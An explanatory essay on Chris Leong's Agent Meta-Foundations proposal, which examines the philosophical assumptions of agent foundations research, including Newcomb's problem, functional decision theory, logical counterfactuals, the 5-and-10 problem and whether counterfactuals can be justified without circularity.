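# Chris Leong's Agent Meta-Foundations: questioning the assumptions behind agent foundations research

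## The proposal and the research it responds to

Agent Meta-Foundations is research that questions the philosophical assumptions of agent foundations before turning them into mathematics. Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed it on 9 April 2019 in a short post, *Agent Foundation Foundations and the Rocket Alignment Problem*. Leong originally called it "Agent Foundations Foundations". In posts from 2022, Leong built on the proposal and offered a prize for work on one of its problems.

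Leong's proposal responds to agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what agents are and how they should reason and decide. An agent here is anything that has goals and acts on them. Researchers pursue this work as groundwork for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the name "agent foundations". Typical questions are how an agent can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full, how it can reason about consequences of its beliefs that it has not yet worked out, and how it can weigh an action that it is not going to take. Leong's work is mostly about the last question.

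Leong begins with the doubts many people have about whether agent foundations research is worth doing. Perfect predictors and cooperation with one's own clones are far from the problems that engineers meet in machine learning. Some critics think that proper safety research involves writing code. Others suspect that the theory covers only very rare cases, that nobody will be able to fit it into the AI systems companies build, or that the safety problems already visible in current systems are more pressing.

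Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, had answered such doubts with *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue on MIRI's website. It is set in a world where nobody has worked out celestial mechanics, and most people assume that a craft will reach the Moon if the pilot points it there and steers. Beth, a researcher, studies how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle an airless, perfectly round Earth. She knows that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon, but she argues that anyone who could plot a real flight would find the cannonball problem easy, so being unable to solve it is a bad sign. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the cannonball problem represents the puzzles of agent foundations and rocket flight represents AI. Beth admits that "it's hard to know in advance which questions are important." She also shares some of her critic's impatience with philosophy,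 so her institute keeps to well-defined mathematical questions, whereas Leong's proposal does not.

### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

Newcomb's problem, the usual test case for this field's mathematics, helps show what a philosophical assumption looks like in the field. Robert Nozick presented the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

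An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The contents of the boxes will not change now.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
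|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Taking box A cannot change what is already in box B, so an agent who follows CDT gives a full box B the same probability, p, whichever act it is considering. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she leaves box B empty, and the agent typically gets $1,000.

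Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rival. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the theory that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both calculators give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and neither causes the other to do so. Likewise the predictor has in her head a good model of how the agent decides, and the model and the agent will nearly always arrive at the same answer. So an agent who follows FDT lets the prediction vary along with the choice:

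- If its procedure outputs "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- If its procedure outputs "two boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

It takes one box.

FDT differs from evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news to hear about oneself, although agents following either theory take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two with a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. The evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The FDT agent smokes because a lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the cancer does not depend on the output of the agent's procedure in the way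 that a prediction does.

(Defenders of CDT are unmoved by the $990,000. They reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, and that one-boxers get rich by choosing badly.)

In formal terms the two theories differ in one place. Both can use an operation called "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation: set one variable in a model by hand, recompute whatever lies downstream of it, and leave the rest alone. If V is the value of the outcome, and we set observations aside, then:

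- CDT: choose the act a that maximises the expectation of V given do(Act = a).
- FDT: choose the a that maximises the expectation of V given do(FDT(P, G) = a).

P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what. To evaluate an action, causal decision theory (CDT) sets a physical fact, what the agent's body does, while functional decision theory (FDT) sets a logical fact, what the agent's decision function returns.

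FDT has difficulty with that second operation. A function that returns "one box" on a given input does so in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336 in every possible world. Yet the agent has to ask what would happen if it returned "two boxes". This kind of supposition, that a fixed computation gives an output other than its actual one, is a logical counterfactual. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. *Functional Decision Theory* requires the graph G as an input and contains no method for constructing it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, has the same gap. According to its abstract, a full specification of the theory will need a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals.

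Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way to avoid counterfactuals that contradict logic. The agent could ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which at least sounds possible. But the predictor modelled the agent's actual function. To keep her prediction consistent with the choice, the agent must imagine her predicting as though its actual function behaved like the substitute, which again contradicts logic.

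They consider this difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that the task cannot be hopeless, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. For the purposes of their argument, they "bracket the question of exactly how she [the agent] achieves this feat of imagination". I doubt the comparison supports their conclusion that strongly, because a mathematician who supposes the conjecture false does not know whether it is, while the FDT agent in their own worked example is almost certain that she will take one box and must still work out what would be the case if her procedure had returned two.

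### The proposal of April 2019

Leong's proposal starts with the habit of going through the claims and results of agent foundations, stopping at whatever is confusing, and investigating until it is clear whether the confusion is one's own, the result needs a patch, or there is a deeper problem. Leong thinks agent foundations puts the mathematics first and the philosophical assumptions second, and Agent Meta-Foundations reverses that order. The eventual aim is still to produce formal theories, but the first step is to work out what researchers want from the mathematics, because rushing out an incorrect formalism wastes time.

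Leong argues for this order on the grounds that philosophy easily goes wrong. Even the best philosophers, who take great care over every step of an argument, come to entirely different conclusions, so people who skim over the philosophical steps are likely to reach bad ones. This is a good reason for caution but a weaker reason to expect that more philosophy will help, because the careful philosophers in Leong's example still disagree.

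Leong names two biases that the work should counter. Mathematicians can find a formalism so elegant that they no longer judge its assumptions objectively, and people who get a correct result from a formalism often conclude that the formalism itself must be correct. FDT shows how the second mistake could happen. Suppose that taking one box is right. The calculation above gives that answer, but only after someone has drawn a graph in which the prediction changes with the choice. Getting that answer isn't evidence that anyone knows how to draw such graphs in general.

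From inside agent foundations, the questions that interest Leong can look like "weird niche issues". One is what a perfect predictor predicts when the situation is impossible. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and offers a lift into town only if she predicts that the passenger will pay on arrival. If she predicts perfectly, she never picks up a person who would not pay, so asking what she predicts such a person would do in town assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong suggests asking instead how the agent would respond to an input that represents being in town, since a program can have a response to an input even when the situation it describes could never arise. Leong noticed afterwards that updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT, already used something very similar.

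Another question is which class of problems a decision theory should do well on. FDT and its relatives handle more cases than CDT, and in *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018) Leong warned that this improvement could leave people "blinded by insight" to what they might be giving up. For instance, a real predictor will probably predict some decision procedures more accurately than others, so an agent's payoff depends on more than its choice.

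In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), published ten weeks before the proposal, Leong tries to give a philosophical account of what logical counterfactuals are, with an informal scheme for others to formalise later. The paper is probably the clearest example of the order of work that Leong recommends.

Leong has pursued similar puzzles. One is how a choice can bear on a prediction made before it without anything travelling back in time. Leong answers that holding the individual fixed also fixes the choice, so varying the choice means comparing different individuals, about whom a good predictor would have made different predictions. Another puzzle, about clones, supposes that one option would turn a person's partial copies into full ones and another would not. The question is whether the person may count the copies when weighing the first option but ignore them when weighing the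 second, even though they exist either way.

Leong credits many others with having done this kind of work before, and calls the boundary between meta-foundations and foundations "somewhat subjective and messy". The distinction lets people ask whether the field has the right balance between formal and philosophical work. In a later update, Leong noticed that the term "meta-foundations" had two senses. In the absolute sense, meta-foundations deals with philosophical assumptions, foundations with formalisms, and machine learning with writing programs. In the relative sense, it means work that responds to the existing body of agent foundations and probes its assumptions further. The two senses differ in what they cover because agent foundations researchers usually do some philosophy themselves, though Leong thinks they often do only the minimum needed to get a theory working. For example, Yudkowsky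 and Soares's defence of one-boxing is philosophy, so it would count in the absolute sense, but not in the relative one, since it supports their theory without re-examining its premises.

### Replies, and a later account of the field

The post drew nine comments. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, questioned the contrast between mathematics and preliminary thinking. He wrote that people can "doodle in math", and that in physics and economics they often do, using equations to sketch a problem as loosely as others would in words. Leong did not dispute this, but worried that someone who stumbles on a mathematical model then falls into confirmation bias when they should be asking whether it makes sense from first principles. Leong feared that this was happening in agent foundations, but gave no example in the reply. Nesov's point somewhat weakens the proposal as it stands, because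 if mathematics can serve for rough sketches, a researcher may sometimes find out what is wrong with an assumption by formalising it early.

The commenter shminux agreed that the work was essential and, judging by a weekly newsletter on alignment research, thought it got too little attention. But shminux wanted a more quantitative approach to philosophy, and offered as an example a toy model of how a predictable universe might arise from randomness. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, cautioned against reading much into which work he summarised. He usually did not feel comfortable enough with agent foundations, or with work on its assumptions, to summarise them properly, so his list of links was a fairer guide than his summaries. Another reader reported trying to do this kind of work, from the tradition of Husserl and Sartre.

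Six years later Alex Altair, who works in agent foundations, described the field in a way that leaves Leong's questions open. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) calls the field not really mathematics and not really science. Scientists look for theories that explain what they have observed, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and those theorems need not describe anything real. Altair wants to understand agents, which are real, by almost exclusively mathematical methods, and spends the time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. Altair does not use experiments, because powerful agents did not yet exist in August 2025 and would be too dangerous to build just to test, and the AI models of the time did not, in Altair's view, display the phenomenon Altair wants to understand. Altair's precedent is the theory of computation, where Alan Turing needed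 some experience of computing to find the right concepts but did not get his results by running experiments. Altair concedes one large difference, which is that agent foundations researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

An anonymous critic wrote a reply longer than the post. The critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar-looking ones fail, and that people can tell them apart only through regular contact with evidence. Computation, the critic thought, might be a rare case of an intuitive idea that can be formalised neatly. When another reader, aysja, cited Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines as products of thinking from first principles, the critic objected to lumping philosophy together with mathematics. The critic considered philosophy necessary for making sense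 of what we observe, but said that mathematics has a "siren-like seduction quality" for those with a bent for it, and makes work look rigorous before anyone has shown that the model suits the problem.

That is nearly the first of Leong's two biases, but the critic wants experiments, while Leong wants the assumptions examined more closely. Experiments could tell us whether real AI systems behave like the agents in the theory. It is much less clear what experiment would help with the graph that FDT needs. However often we watch an agent take one box, we don't observe what would have been in the box if the same fixed procedure had returned a different answer.

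## Constructing the choices an agent did not make

A complete physical description of an agent and its surroundings leaves only one possible future. (Under quantum mechanics, physics fixes the probabilities instead of the outcome, but the agent doesn't get to choose those either.) Yet a decision theory is supposed to pick the best of several options. If an agent is going to take one box, then its taking both boxes was never going to happen, so it is unclear what we are comparing when we call one choice the best.

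Leong begins his January 2019 answer by accepting the difficulty. Given a complete description, the agent can do only one thing, so saying that it should do that thing is correct but useless. The same problem can arise with much less information. Anyone who knows the payoffs, and knows that the agent always maximises its payoff, already knows what it will do unless two options tie. To get a real decision problem, somebody has to construct the alternatives.

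### Raw and decision counterfactuals

Suppose a prisoner betrays her partner, and we want to know what would have happened if she had stayed silent. We could change only her choice and leave everything before it as it was. Leong calls the result a decision counterfactual, and CDT relies on this kind. It is inconsistent with its own past, because the prisoner is the sort of person who betrays until the last moment, when she stays silent with nothing to explain the change. Alternatively, we could change whatever in her past has to change for her to be someone who stays silent. That gives a raw counterfactual, an alternative world model that is consistent throughout, including its past.

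Leong thinks we ultimately care about raw counterfactuals, since an inconsistent world could not have existed. But decision counterfactuals take far less work and usually give the same answer. Suppose a driver turned left and wonders about turning right. A consistent alternative would need a slightly different brain a moment earlier, then different causes of that brain state, and so on back. Nobody has the data to work this out. As long as nothing on the road depends on those earlier changes, the driver ends up in the same place with or without them, so we can leave them out.

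In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would have filled the box differently for a different agent. If the predictor is perfect, the decision counterfactual gives the two-boxer $1,001,000, which no agent could collect, while the raw counterfactual gives the two-boxer $1,000.

FDT comes closer, but it needs a logical counterfactual about the agent's function, f. Leong would replace f with a different function, f′, that actually returns the other answer and otherwise resembles f. The replacement would apply to the agent and to every process linked to it, including the predictor's model. Leong leaves open which resemblances matter.

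The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz had made a similar suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, thinks that FDT gives "insane recommendations", but he also suggests that its agent need not suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is true of some possible agents and false of others. When mathematicians suppose something false in a proof, they accept whatever follows from it, even a contradiction. By that rule, the false supposition that FDT recommends two-boxing would imply that box B is empty and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities would break down too, because it has to stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out.

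Yudkowsky and Soares had objected to substitutes of this kind because the predictor modelled the agent's actual function. This objection can be answered for raw counterfactuals, because in them the predictor met a different agent and modelled that one. But neither Schwarz nor Leong provides a way to tell what else should differ. If the agent has a cousin who reasons in much the same way, for example, "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes" doesn't settle what the cousin does. Schwarz raises a related question about FDT, which is whether its answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to one problem were different. The same question applies to f′.

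### Erasure in Transparent Newcomb

The description of ordinary Newcomb's problem fits both a one-boxer and a two-boxer, so an outside observer can compare how they do without giving the problem any special treatment.

Transparent Newcomb, in which the agent can see into both boxes, is harder. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. So if the agent sees the million, it must be about to take only that box, and no other choice is consistent with the problem's description.

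Leong deals with this by erasure, which means dropping selected information from a problem so that more than one consistent choice remains. It goes as follows:

1. Drop everything that says which choice the agent will make.
2. Drop the sight of the million too, because anyone who knows the box is full can work out the choice.
3. List the agents that now fit. One would take a single box, so it finds the million and leaves with $1,000,000. The other would take both, so it finds the second box empty and leaves with $1,000.
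4. Compare the two. The one-boxer does better.

This changes the question from what an agent looking at a million dollars should do to which agent does best, whatever it sees. Schwarz would object, because he is concerned with the agent in front of the full box, who can pick up an extra $1,000.

Step 3 also has a problem. The predictor leaves the two-boxer's box empty because of what it thinks the two-boxer would do on seeing a full one, but no two-boxer can ever see a full one. Leong handles this as in Parfit's hitchhiker, by asking how the agent responds to an input. The procedure in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* is to take a series of observations that some other agent could really have, here a one-boxer seeing the million, feed it to the two-boxer's decision algorithm, and record the output. The output is "take both", so the predictor leaves the box empty.

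A simpler fix is to give the predictor a tiny error rate. If she wrongly gave a lift to one non-payer in 10,000, we could ask in the ordinary way what that non-payer does in town. Leong rejects this because an agent may reasonably want to act differently towards a perfect predictor than towards an almost perfect one.

By November 2019 Leong thought it misleading to talk of erasing the sight of the million. He preferred to say that we loosen an assumption, from "the agent sees a full box" to "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one". One reader answered with a short computer program in which two-boxing was a consistent outcome. Leong accepted the looser reading the program relied on, but replied that the reader still had to justify it as a reading of the original problem. That seems right, since the program would run even if it misrepresented the problem.

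### Choices that lead to further choices

Erasing too much can also go wrong. Leong adds a second stage to Transparent Newcomb. An agent that takes one box then gets to choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both gets to choose between $0 and $10 million. Adding the two stages gives these totals:

| | Lower second payment | Higher second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
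| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $10,001,000 |

If we erase everything about how the agent decides, "take both boxes" no longer has a definite value, because some agents who do it end up with $1,000 and others with over $10 million. If we keep the fact that the agent maximises its payoff, we can infer that it would take the higher second payment, but we can also infer which boxes it takes, so only one choice is consistent again.

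Averaging over the possible agents doesn't solve this. If the $10 million were $1.5 million and each second payment were equally likely, two-boxing would average $751,000 and one-boxing $1,001,500, so one-boxing would look better. Yet an agent that took both boxes and then the $1.5 million would get $1,501,000, more than any one-boxer.

Leong's solution is to compare whole policies. A policy fixes all three decisions in advance: which boxes to take, what to choose after taking one, and what to choose after taking both. Each policy has a single total, so we can safely forget that the agent is a maximiser and pick the policy with the highest total. In Leong's version the best policy takes both boxes and then the $10 million.

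### The 5-and-10 problem

A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and an agent may take one. The choice is hard only for certain agents, such as one that knows its own source code and chooses by proving statements of the form "if I take this bill, I get that much". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true whether or not its second half is true. Suppose the agent finds a proof that it will take the $5. Then "I take the $10" is false, so it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get $0". It compares $0 with $5 and takes the $5, which makes the original proof correct.

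Researchers have found ways to block this. One is a rule, known as playing chicken with the universe, that makes the agent do something else if it ever proves that it will take an action. A consistent agent with this rule never finds such a proof. Another is to have the agent take each action at random with some tiny probability, so that it can't rule any of them out.

Leong would have the agent forget that it is a maximiser and remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it should take the $10. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets the agent act as though it had forgotten that it is a maximiser.

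Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, disagreed at length in the comments on Leong's post. Leong imagined a theorist who is given a complete universe, including the agent, and judges whether the agent chose well. Demski imagined a theorist who is given a universe with the agent missing and has to design one. That agent must know its own code and take the $10 for reasons that also work in other problems. Leong's theorist can use the calculation with p to see that $10 is the better choice, but the calculation doesn't explain how to build an agent that knows what to forget, which Demski's theorist has to do.

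Demski also denied that a choice becomes trivial once the agent can predict it. Suppose a perfect predictor cooks you dinner and serves only dishes she predicts you will eat. If you find a dish in front of you, you can infer that you will eat it. On this view, you should still be the sort of person who refuses food you dislike, because choosing well includes making bad situations impossible, and she will never serve you a dish you would refuse.

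Leong replied that if we allow choices that contradict the situation, we need to know which of them count as options. Demski answered that we can find this out from the agent's code, since the options are whichever choices the agent considers. Leong was not satisfied, because we may want to criticise an agent for never considering a good option.

The most damaging objection was that forgetting has too many free parameters. Demski thought that saying "find the right thing to forget" did as little to reduce the problem as saying "find the right logical counterfactual". Leong answered that moral theories such as deontology also have many free parameters, and that it would at least be easier to justify caring about consistent alternatives. But Leong admitted having spent little time on how to decide what to forget. In Transparent Newcomb, the choice of what to forget looks obvious partly because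 we already know we want to compare a one-boxer with a two-boxer. By March 2021, Leong no longer endorsed the erasure model.

### Jessica Taylor's formalism

The 5-and-10 problem came up again in 2022, in an exchange that tests Leong's rule of philosophy before formalism. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had modelled the problem in linear logic, where using a statement can use it up, just as a dollar spent on a candy bar can't also buy gum. In Taylor's model, taking either bill uses up the starting situation, so the agent can take only one. Taking a bill also produces a token that records the choice, and the agent needs this token to conclude what its own program returns. Before acting, the agent can construct one proof that leads to $5 and another that leads to $10, although it will carry out only one.

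Leong liked the formalism but thought that its success with the 5-and-10 problem proved little. Leong argued that the problem comes from using the "if" of logic as a counterfactual "if", and that almost any system that doesn't do this will avoid it. Leong wanted philosophical arguments for the system instead of a list of its nice properties.

Taylor replied that she hadn't built it for that purpose and had put those proofs in an appendix. She wanted a precise framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that its choices are the output of a particular program. Her formalism therefore started from a philosophical question, the puzzle of free will and determinism.

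She showed that the 5-and-10 problem also affects agents that don't rely on proofs. An evidential agent values the $10 by what it expects to happen given that it takes it. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and the expectation conditional on taking it is undefined. Leong conceded that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still thought it was hard only for particular systems.

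Leong's general point still holds, because a right answer in one case doesn't show that a formalism is right. But here the philosophical diagnosis was too narrow, and it took a case from a different formal theory to show this. The exchange gives some support to Nesov's 2019 claim that people can use mathematics to sketch a problem before they understand it.

### The ontological shift

In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (July 2022), Leong describes a conversation with the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, who treats decision theory as asking what source code an agent should run, rather than what it should choose with some unpredictable free will. This helped Leong see the subject as involving an ontological shift, a change in one's view of what exists. We ordinarily think that several futures are open and that we pick one, but a deterministic world has only one possible future, so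 we have to find something in that world to replace those options.

Leong explored this in a post of August 2022. We want two things from the replacement, and Newcomb's problem doesn't let us have both:

- **Comparability.** The past should be the same for every option, so that the comparison is fair.
- **Consistency.** The prediction should match the choice, the box should hold the million only if the predictor expected one-boxing, and each moment should follow from the last by the laws of physics.

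If we hold the past fixed, the agent makes a choice that its past rules out. If we instead change the past to fit each choice, one option comes with a full box and the other with an empty one, so we may no longer be comparing two choices in the same situation.

Philosophers know a version of this conflict. Gallow (2022) argues in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that, under deterministic laws, standard theories can't keep two natural claims about what would have happened if you had chosen differently. One is that nothing would have broken the laws of nature, and the other is that the universe would still have begun in the same way. Gallow proposes a theory meant to keep both, but Schwarz says in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* that he is not convinced.

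The conflict undermined Leong's own case for one-boxing. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* (2021), Leong had imagined a student who reasons that the result of Friday's exam is already fixed and so goes to the beach. The student forgets that the result is fixed partly through their own decision, which is fixed too. If we imagine alternatives to what happens, we may include ones in which the student studies and passes. Leong argued that the only further requirement in Newcomb's problem is that the alternatives have different pasts as well. We construct such an alternative by working backwards from the choice, but inside it causes still come before their effects.

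In August 2022 Leong called this insufficient. It shows that one-boxing doesn't need backwards causation, but not why consistency should matter more than comparability. Leong had once been inclined to say that the consistency conditions simply define Newcomb's problem, but now thought that this made counterfactuals a matter of social convention, which can describe how people reason without establishing how they should.

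*Decisions* (December 2022) tentatively favors consistency. Leong argues that in Newcomb's problem we have to carry at least some effects of the choice back into the past. Doing so gives up the main benefit of a fixed past, so we may as well carry back all of them. We then have one complete universe for each choice, and we imagine someone outside them all picking the best. This doesn't restart the puzzle, because the outsider is in none of the universes, so the predictor never predicts the outsider's choice.

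This doesn't settle the matter, because a defender of CDT won't carry anything back in the first place. Leong also tells us to pick the best universe once we have established that the comparison is fair, but the August post left open whether it is. Leong says the arguments aren't conclusive and hopes that, if they are mistaken, the error will at least be productive.

Nesov had replied to the August post with another way to think about the past, using a "logical time" separate from physical time. We start with an incomplete description of the world and move forward in logical time by filling in details. When the detail is an agent's decision, we fill it in simultaneously in the agent and in every prediction of it. This might make the options in Newcomb's problem somewhat comparable again, since both would start from the same incomplete description. Transparent Newcomb would still be awkward,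 because the description would have to leave out the million that the agent can see, and we would again have to decide what to omit. Nesov thought that filling in the details probably depends on what the agent values, which brings his account closer to the social convention that Leong wanted to avoid.

Taylor replied by assuming from the start that agents can make choices. Without that assumption, she wrote, we could still give each action a score, but there would be no sense in which an agent "can" choose the highest-scoring one. She argued that the assumption is compatible with physical causes, including causes of the agent's own behaviour. Leong agreed that a bare list of scores leaves something out, but preferred to treat counterfactuals as useful stories and to use evolution to explain our urge to tell them. Leong thought such stories aren't arbitrary, because they carry lessons evolution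 has instilled in us, and asked Taylor why, given that explanation, the choices still had to be actual.

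## Whether counterfactuals can be justified without using them

If counterfactuals are useful stories, we need a way to tell which ones are more useful. Leong concluded in June 2021 that every answer to this problem is circular, because we have to use counterfactuals to show that one way of constructing them is better than another.

### The argument of June 2021

Leong had struggled for about a year with the question of what counterfactuals are for, and made progress by swapping it for a more concrete one: why don't agents construct crazy counterfactuals? Leong could have expected the world to explode on publication of the post, or filled in the future with random events. Leong's account of what would be wrong with that goes roughly like this:

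1. Counterfactuals are tools. People construct them, and they belong to our picture of the world and not to the world itself.
2. We judge tools by their usefulness. Nobody rejects the exploding world for being ugly. We reject it because an agent who reasoned that way would do worse.
3. "Would do worse" is a comparison between possible worlds. We imagine some agents with sane counterfactuals and some with crazy ones, and use a measure such as expected value to score them across a range of worlds.
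4. Somebody has to choose that range. It would be crazy to admit only our own world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. But if we ask why, the answer is again that agents who relied on this range would do poorly, and to say so we have to imagine how they would do in various possible worlds.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Two agents can each either go to work, which pays $100 in any world, or search for a fountain of gold, which pays $1,000 if there is one and nothing otherwise. Agent A admits only worlds without fountains. Agent B also admits worlds with fountains, and thinks the two kinds equally likely. A goes to work and B searches. Each then scores both policies over the worlds it admits:

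| | Value of working | Value of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by A | $100 | $0 |
| Scored by B | $100 | $500 |

Each agent finds that its own policy is better. The table has no neutral row that we could use to support our intuition that B is being silly.

A commenter objected that agents don't have to be this stubborn. B knows that it isn't omniscient, so if A knows more about geology, B should accept what A says about which worlds are possible. This is a good point against the idea that every set of possible worlds confirms itself. But B still has to use its existing beliefs to decide whom to trust.

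The claim that counterfactuals are tools also needs some defence. Leong reaches it by rejecting the philosopher David Lewis's view that all possible worlds exist just as ours does. Leong finds this absurd and concludes that people must construct counterfactuals, at least in part. Another commenter pointed out that there are positions in between. Many philosophers think that possibilities really exist, but not, as Lewis held, as concrete worlds like ours. Leong's argument does not address this view, but that may not matter much, because even someone who believes in real possibilities has to work out which ones exist and which are relevant to a decision.

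### Yudkowsky, Kant and an unfinished theory

A justification is circular if it relies, at some step, on the belief or method it is meant to support. Leong does not treat circularity in justifying counterfactuals as a reason to give up on them. Leong grants that circular justification is less than ideal, but thinks it is better than reaching a point where we can offer no justification at all.

Leong relies here on an essay by Yudkowsky about why we should expect the sun to rise tomorrow. We can cite past sunrises, then the laws of physics, then the past success of simple theories. Each answer assumes that the future will resemble the past, and our evidence for that assumption is that it has held so far. Yudkowsky keeps examining the assumption rather than declaring it beyond question, and he uses the best reasoning he has because he has no other.

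Leong compares the result with Kant's view that the mind brings certain basic ideas, such as causation, to its experience and cannot think without them. For Leong, the basic idea is possibility. Physicists imagine frictionless balls, mathematicians entertain propositions that may be false, and it is hard to see how anyone could start reasoning without considering possibilities. But Kant thought we knew about space and time independently of experience, and physicists later changed their views of both because of the evidence for relativity, so Leong wants a starting point that can be revised in light of evidence.

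A commenter who leans towards evidential decision theory doubted that "counterfactual" refers to one basic thing. When we ask what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, the commenter argued, we rely on a loose convention, much as we do with the word "chair". The convention helps us communicate, but we don't have to use the same kind of counterfactual when making decisions. If that is right, we might avoid the circularity Leong describes by using one kind of counterfactual to justify another, although the first kind would then need its own justification. Leong agreed with most of this but thought that all the kinds probably come from the same underlying intuitions, which are produced by something like an inner simulator that can represent situations that aren't actual.

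At the end of the 2021 post, Leong writes of feeling certain of understanding counterfactuals much better, but not knowing how to turn this understanding into a concrete theory, or even how it helped. There were too many ways to make a circular set of beliefs consistent, and Leong had almost no idea how to choose between them.

### The prize

On 1 January 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea that counterfactuals make sense only from within the counterfactual perspective. An entry could work out what the idea implies for decision theory, weigh the arguments for and against it, review the literature, or restate existing ideas more clearly. Another $100 would go to the best short piece, such as a Twitter thread. Leong would be the only judge, and would prefer a passable post that engaged closely with the idea to an excellent one that only touched on it.

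Leong presented the prize as part of Agent Meta-Foundations. People are confused about what counterfactuals are and how to construct them, and Leong believed that settling some foundational questions, including this one, would clear up much of the confusion. Leong also offered the prize because working on the idea alone was lonely and good feedback was hard to get. In April the prize went to tailcalled for *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, which seeks a less circular justification in evolution.

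In the 2021 post, Leong argued that we need counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals. The announcement made a stronger claim, that we need them even to understand what counterfactuals are. In a footnote, Leong conceded that these claims are different and tried to connect them. Leong wrote that someone without the concept of a counterfactual could shuffle symbols by rule but could not understand what they were doing, because even describing the procedure requires saying things like "if given this string, do that".

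The footnote probably doesn't fully support Leong's claim. A rule of this sort covers strings that never arrive, so anyone who understands it has some grasp of possibility. But they could understand it without knowing what else about the world would be different if another string had arrived, and that is the knowledge decision theorists lack.

### Whether Pearl had already solved it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals treats how we reason and communicate about remote possibilities as a separate question from how our experience of the actual world can justify such thinking. Several replies to Leong answered the question about reasoning, but the 2021 argument was about justification.

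Zack Davis, for example, held that Pearl's causal models already account for what counterfactuals are. A causal model consists of equations that give each variable's value in terms of the variables it depends on, plus background facts that the equations don't determine. We evaluate a counterfactual by applying Pearl's "do" operation to one of the variables.

Within a day of the announcement, a contributor called Darmani had posted an entry that works through an example. *What is a Counterfactual* describes a casino game in which a player wins by guessing a die roll to within 1. The whole game fits into three instructions:

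1. Set *roll* to a random whole number from 1 to 6.
2. Set *guess* to the player's number.
3. If *roll* and *guess* differ by at most 1, the player wins.

Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels, and questions at each level take more information to answer than those at the level below. The lowest level is prediction from observation. Mary always plays 6, so she wins on a 5 or a 6. Anyone who watches her long enough will see her win about a third of the time, even without knowing the rules. The next level is intervention. Suppose we persuade Mary to play 2 from now on. Nobody has seen her do this, but we can work out from the rules that she will win on a 1, 2 or 3, which is half the time.

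Counterfactuals are at the top. Mary plays 2 and loses, though we don't see the die, and a bystander remarks that she should have played 4. To find out whether he is right, we take three steps:

- Abduction: we work backwards from what we saw. Mary lost with a 2, so *roll* was 4, 5 or 6.
- Intervention: we change the second instruction so that *guess* is 4, and leave *roll* alone.
- Prediction: we run the third instruction. Mary wins if the roll was 4 or 5 and loses if it was 6, so her chance of winning would have been 2/3.

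If we hadn't seen her lose, we would have given a guess of 4 only a 1/2 chance of winning, because it wins on a 3, 4 or 5. Darmani helped design a programming language that supports random choice, conditioning on observations, and intervention. These three features were enough for the language to compute counterfactuals.

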